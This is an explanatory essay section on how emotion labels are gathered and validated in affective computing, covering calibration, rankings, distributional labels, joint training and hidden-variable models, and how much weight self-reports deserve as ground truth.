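### Learning how each person uses words and scales

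Some systematic errors come from the scale or the vocabulary. Cang, Feng and MacLean, in *What's In a Name*, had 20 people place ten emotion words on a line from "relaxed" to "stressed" before playing a tense video game. Afterwards the players watched a recording of the game and described their feelings to an interviewer, then watched it again while moving a joystick between relaxed and stressed. If one player thinks of "alert" as a relaxed state and another as a stressed one, their word placements record the difference.

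The results don't yet show that calibrating the words produces better labels. The words and the joystick fell on the same side of the midpoint 68.6% of the time, and their correlation was only 0.25. The calibration may still have worked, since people may have moved the joystick too late or remembered the game differently the second time. To find out, researchers would need to compare calibrated words with uncalibrated ones. The procedure also took about two hours per person, which is a long time for labels on one gaming session.

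An easier approach is to subtract each person's average rating. If the presenter always reports 10 points less anxiety than she feels, subtracting her average removes the error. It also removes any real difference in average anxiety between her and a calmer colleague, so the labels can support only claims such as "more anxious than usual for her".

Another approach is to test people on something with a known answer. In *Knowing Your Annotator*, Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) had 20 people use a mouse wheel to track the brightness of a green screen and the pitch of a sound. They then watched 30 gameplay videos and judged how engaged the player was in each. Performance on the simple tests predicted with up to 80% accuracy who would be a reliable annotator, meaning one who agreed with the others. This is a quick way to find people who aren't paying attention or whose headphones don't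 work, but someone who passes may still misjudge whether they are anxious.

### Ranking moments instead of rating them

In *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions*, Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso (2021) argue that people are better at comparing feelings than at giving them absolute values. *Emotions as Ambiguity-aware Ordinal Representations* (2025) gives the usual reason, that people struggle to map their feelings consistently onto a fixed scale.

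Rankings work well even when people use a rating scale differently. If a presenter's anxiety at three moments is 20, 30 and 90, and she reports 10, 20 and 80, she has still put the moments in the right order. Rankings don't help if she misremembers which moment was worst, or hides her anxiety only when the talk turns to her manager's project.

Rankings also leave out how intense a feeling was, information that many applications need. Someone who was calm throughout a talk still has a most anxious moment, and a ranking can't show that they were barely anxious even then.

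Collecting rankings can be laborious. Comparing every pair among 20 moments takes 190 comparisons, and 40 moments take 780. *Towards General Models of Player Experience* (2021) recommends a compromise in which people move a rating up or down without fixed limits, and researchers use only the changes.

Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAB*, tested rankings with such ratings from more than 120 people who had played nine video games. They trained one system to predict a player's level of arousal and an otherwise identical one to predict whether it would rise, fall or stay the same from one second to the next. In all nine games, the second system was better at finding the turning points in players' ratings. This is good evidence for using rankings to detect changes. It doesn't show whether rankings describe feelings more accurately, because the study only tested how well the systems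 detected changes and judged them against the players' own ratings.

Moon and colleagues then used the system to save people work. Twenty-five players rated only the stretches around predicted turning points, and the researchers filled in the rest. When players could preview each clip first, they found this less tiring than rating the whole game and felt more confident. It didn't necessarily save time, since the clips covered 68% of the game on average and watching each one twice could take longer than rating everything once.

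### Allowing more than one answer, or none

Letting people select more than one emotion removes the random error from making someone who is both angry and sad choose between the two. An "unsure" option similarly reduces the error from guessing. *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (2026) warns that systems that output a single label seem more precise than they are. Labels that record uncertainty would at least make it possible to train a system to indicate it.

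Letting people answer "unsure" makes scores harder to compare. If they use it for their most confusing feelings and the developer drops those recordings, the test gets easier, and the system may look more accurate than it will be in use.

In *Investigating the Reliability of Self-report Data in the Wild*, Gao, Rahaman and colleagues (2021) had 23 school students report for four weeks how engaged they had been in class. The students could also rate their confidence in their answers, and those who took longer over the survey tended to be more confident. Gao and colleagues suggest giving more weight to answers that took longer. But some students were nearly always confident and others rarely were, so a developer who weighted answers by confidence would partly be giving more weight to the confident students. Confidence also did little to predict how accurately people remembered their feelings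 about the 2016 election.

### Keeping the whole distribution

When several listeners label a clip, developers usually keep only the most common answer. If three listeners hear joy and two hear surprise, the label becomes "joy". Developers could instead train the system on 60% joy and 40% surprise.

Giordano and colleagues compared the two methods on their Italian recordings. Systems trained either way picked the most popular emotion about equally well, with an average hit rate per emotion of 0.73 for the first method and 0.74 for the second. But training on the full votes made the predicted percentages more accurate, cutting the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.16. This score adds up the squared differences between predicted and actual shares. In the example, a system that predicted 100% joy would correctly identify the most popular emotion but still have a Brier score of 0.32 (0.4² + 0.4²).

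Recording the distribution of listeners' labels preserves their disagreement but doesn't correct their errors. If all five listeners hear boredom in an anxious presenter's voice, the distribution will be 100% boredom.

It is also harder to apply to self-reports, because only one person provides the label. The presenter could divide 100 points between anxiety and excitement, but a 60–40 split might mean she felt both, or that she felt one and can't tell which. The form needs to specify what the points mean.

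### Training on both kinds of label

Another idea is to train one system on both self-reports and observers' labels, so that learning to predict one helps it predict the other. Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2016 with 967 acted speaking turns from IEMOCAP. Their training method favored using the same features of the voice and face to predict both labels. They hoped that observers' labels would even out the quirks of individual actors, and that the actors' self-reports would help explain why observers found some expressions hard to read.

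The table shows average F1 scores across voice, face and both combined. "Feature learning" is an extra step in which the system first learned patterns from recordings without using their labels.

| Training | Actors' own labels | Observers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Joint | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Separate, with feature learning | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Joint, with feature learning | 0.55 | 0.54 |

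The differences between methods were statistically significant for observers' labels but not for the actors' own. For turns that the actors had given more than one label, combining joint training with feature learning lowered the score for self-labels from 0.62 to 0.58, mostly because of the feature learning.

These actors were also labelling how their performance came across, so even a large gain wouldn't have shown that the system was better at detecting what people feel. *Building a Dialogue Corpus Annotated with Expressed and Experienced Emotions* (2022) reports another small benefit from joint training, about one point in one comparison. When El-Tawil and colleagues trained the speech system on observers' labels and then added actors' self-reports, it got much worse at predicting other people's valence.

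Joint training on self-reports and observers' labels mainly helps with random error, because two imperfect labels provide more evidence about what they have in common. It helps little when the two differ systematically. If a presenter feels anxious but sounds bored, the features that best predict her colleagues' labels may predict her own poorly.

### Treating the feeling as hidden

Some statistical models treat nobody's answer as the truth. They assume that a hidden feeling lies behind several imperfect measures and estimate how good each measure is from how well they agree. With three measures whose errors are unrelated, a simple version of the calculation is:

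reliability of self-report = (correlation with heart rate × correlation with partner's rating) / correlation between heart rate and partner's rating

If self-reports correlate with heart rate at 0.30 and with a partner's ratings at 0.40, and those two correlate with each other at 0.20, the estimate is 0.30 × 0.40 / 0.20 = 0.60.

The weak point is the assumption that the errors are independent. Suppose that some people hide their anxiety both on the form and from their partner. Their self-reports and their partners' ratings will then be wrong in the same direction, which might raise the correlation between the two from 0.40 to 0.55. Successfully hiding anxiety would therefore raise the estimated reliability to 0.83, and the model would give the self-reports more weight.

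A similar mistake happened in a study of children's interviews, *Multi-Source Emotion Annotation in Children's Language* (Said and Villaneau, 2026). Several language models labeled the valence of what French-speaking children said about their parents' roles. The Dawid–Skene method then estimated each annotator's error rate from the pattern of agreement. It put GPT-5.2's accuracy at 90.7%, compared with 71.0% when measured against human experts' labels. The models shared a tendency to label statements neutral, and the method counted their agreement as accuracy.

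Other models apply the same idea to one person's answers over time. *A Restricted Latent Class Hidden Markov Model for Polytomous Responses* (2025) fits such a model to repeated reports of mood, valence, arousal and personality. The best version had three hidden dimensions with three levels each, and seven of the ten mood words were related to only one of them. Such models can separate lasting patterns from passing noise. But all the measures come from the same person, so if she plays down every unpleasant feeling, the model's estimate of her hidden state will also be too positive.

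Hidden-variable models are most useful when the measures are likely to go wrong for different reasons. This makes the models hard to use, because researchers have to collect at least three suitable measures for the same moments.

### One measure among several, or the final word?

These models fit the view that a self-report is one measure of emotion among several. Jolly and colleagues describe feelings as hidden states that researchers infer from behaviour, faces, bodily signals and self-reports. They note that no current method can track these states objectively and reliably. Gao and colleagues go further and call it risky to use self-reports as ground truth.

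Gao and colleagues illustrate the risk with three students in the same class. Two had similar patterns of skin conductance but rated their engagement at 4.2 and 3.2 out of 5. A third had a different pattern and rated it at 4.4. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that reported and physiological engagement can diverge. But skin conductance also rises with physical effort, and students with similar patterns aren't necessarily equally engaged, so the example gives no reason to trust the wristband data over the students' ratings.

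On the opposite view, nobody else can overrule a person about his or her own emotion. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, defends it with an argument about the limits of measurement:

1. People who label the same expression often disagree, and some of this disagreement would remain however many of them a researcher asked.
2. A realistic number of annotators isn't enough to estimate that remaining disagreement well for a single case.
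3. A system can therefore be very confident without having recovered what the emotion means.
4. Nobody should treat a system as the authority on something it can't recover.
5. The person having the emotion has access to its context that the system lacks, so the final say belongs to that person.

The first three steps, which are about disagreement among annotators, are a good reason to distrust a confident system, but they don't show that the person is right. The case for trusting the self-report depends mostly on the last step, which is stronger for some people and situations than for others. Someone with alexithymia, for example, may have privileged access to the context and still not know what he feels.

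However, Inoshita is mainly arguing about who should have the final say, not who is most accurate. If a car displays a warning that the driver is angry and he denies it, there are good reasons to let him switch it off, even if the warning is sometimes right. A researcher can respect that decision and still estimate how often drivers' reports are wrong.

The case for putting self-reports first when judging accuracy is that researchers need them to interpret other measures. A fast heartbeat can be a reason to check someone's report that they feel calm, but it can't replace that report as a measure of how anxious they feel.

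It seems reasonable to treat a sincere, prompt report as the best single measure of a felt emotion, and to override it only for a specific reason, such as a manager reading the forms or a participant giving the same answer to every question. A mismatch with facial expression or heart rate usually isn't enough. Calling these reports "ground truth" does little harm if the developer also states how inaccurate they are likely to be. "Self-reported anxiety" is still a better name for the target than "anxiety", because it makes clear that the system has matched people's reports.

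*Fluent but Unfeeling* uses self-disclosed emotions as ground truth because researchers consider them ecologically valid, which roughly means that they come from real life. This is an advantage over acted emotions, but people also conceal and misremember their feelings.

### What developers should state about their labels

Anyone who publishes a dataset should report the exact question, who answered it and when, and who could see the answers. These details determine which claims the labels can support and where systematic errors are likely.

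Researchers should also state how much material each label covers. In MuSE, El-Tawil and colleagues compared speakers' ratings with the speech system's predictions for whole monologues and found a CCC of 0.26 for valence. The CCC fell to 0.11 when they applied each monologue's rating to every short segment of it. Each segment gave the system less speech to analyze, and one rating may not fit every segment.

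When a self-report was collected also affects whether it can serve as ground truth. Sakimura (2025), in *Long-Term Variability in Physiological-Arousal Relationships for Robust Emotion Estimation*, recorded bodily signals and self-reports from 24 people at work over two three-month periods. A system trained on data from the first period was 5% less accurate on the second. The participants' bodily reactions may have changed between the periods, or the way they used the arousal scale may have. In either case, developers can't assume that older labels still fit.

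If a dataset includes both self-reports and observers' labels, its developers should store them separately and explain whether one influenced the other. *Smile on the Face, Sadness in the Eyes* (2025) presents a dataset with separate labels for people's emotions and their facial expressions. But its developers first used a model to label the expressions and accepted the labels that matched the emotion labels. Experts relabelled only the mismatches. Some of the agreement between the two sets may therefore come from this procedure, which matters for studies of how often faces match feelings.

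Giordano and colleagues recommend that studies using observers' labels report the number of listeners, how far they agreed and how the researchers broke ties. In their own results, systems trained on the most popular answer matched it for 92% of the clips on which all listeners agreed, but for only 48% of the clips with a tie, where the order of the categories in a list determined the "correct" answer.

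Reliability figures are necessary, but they are weak evidence that the labels measure emotion. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) audited the paper behind GoEmotions, a widely used collection of Reddit comments with emotion labels. The GoEmotions paper reported how well raters agreed, but did not test whether the labels were distinct from a comment's topic, style or length, or whether they predicted anything outside the dataset.

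An evaluation should also report the score that a perfect system could be expected to get, and separate results for any groups that may have answered differently. It should show whether the system tracks changes within a person or only differences between people.

For a collection of talks like the presenter's, the description of the labels could be this short: "Speakers rated how anxious they had felt during the whole talk, from 0 to 100, within five minutes of finishing. Their managers could not see the ratings. When we repeated the question, the two answers typically differed by 11 points." A developer could use those labels to test whether a system detects which talks made people more anxious, but not whether it detects the presenter's panic on the third slide.
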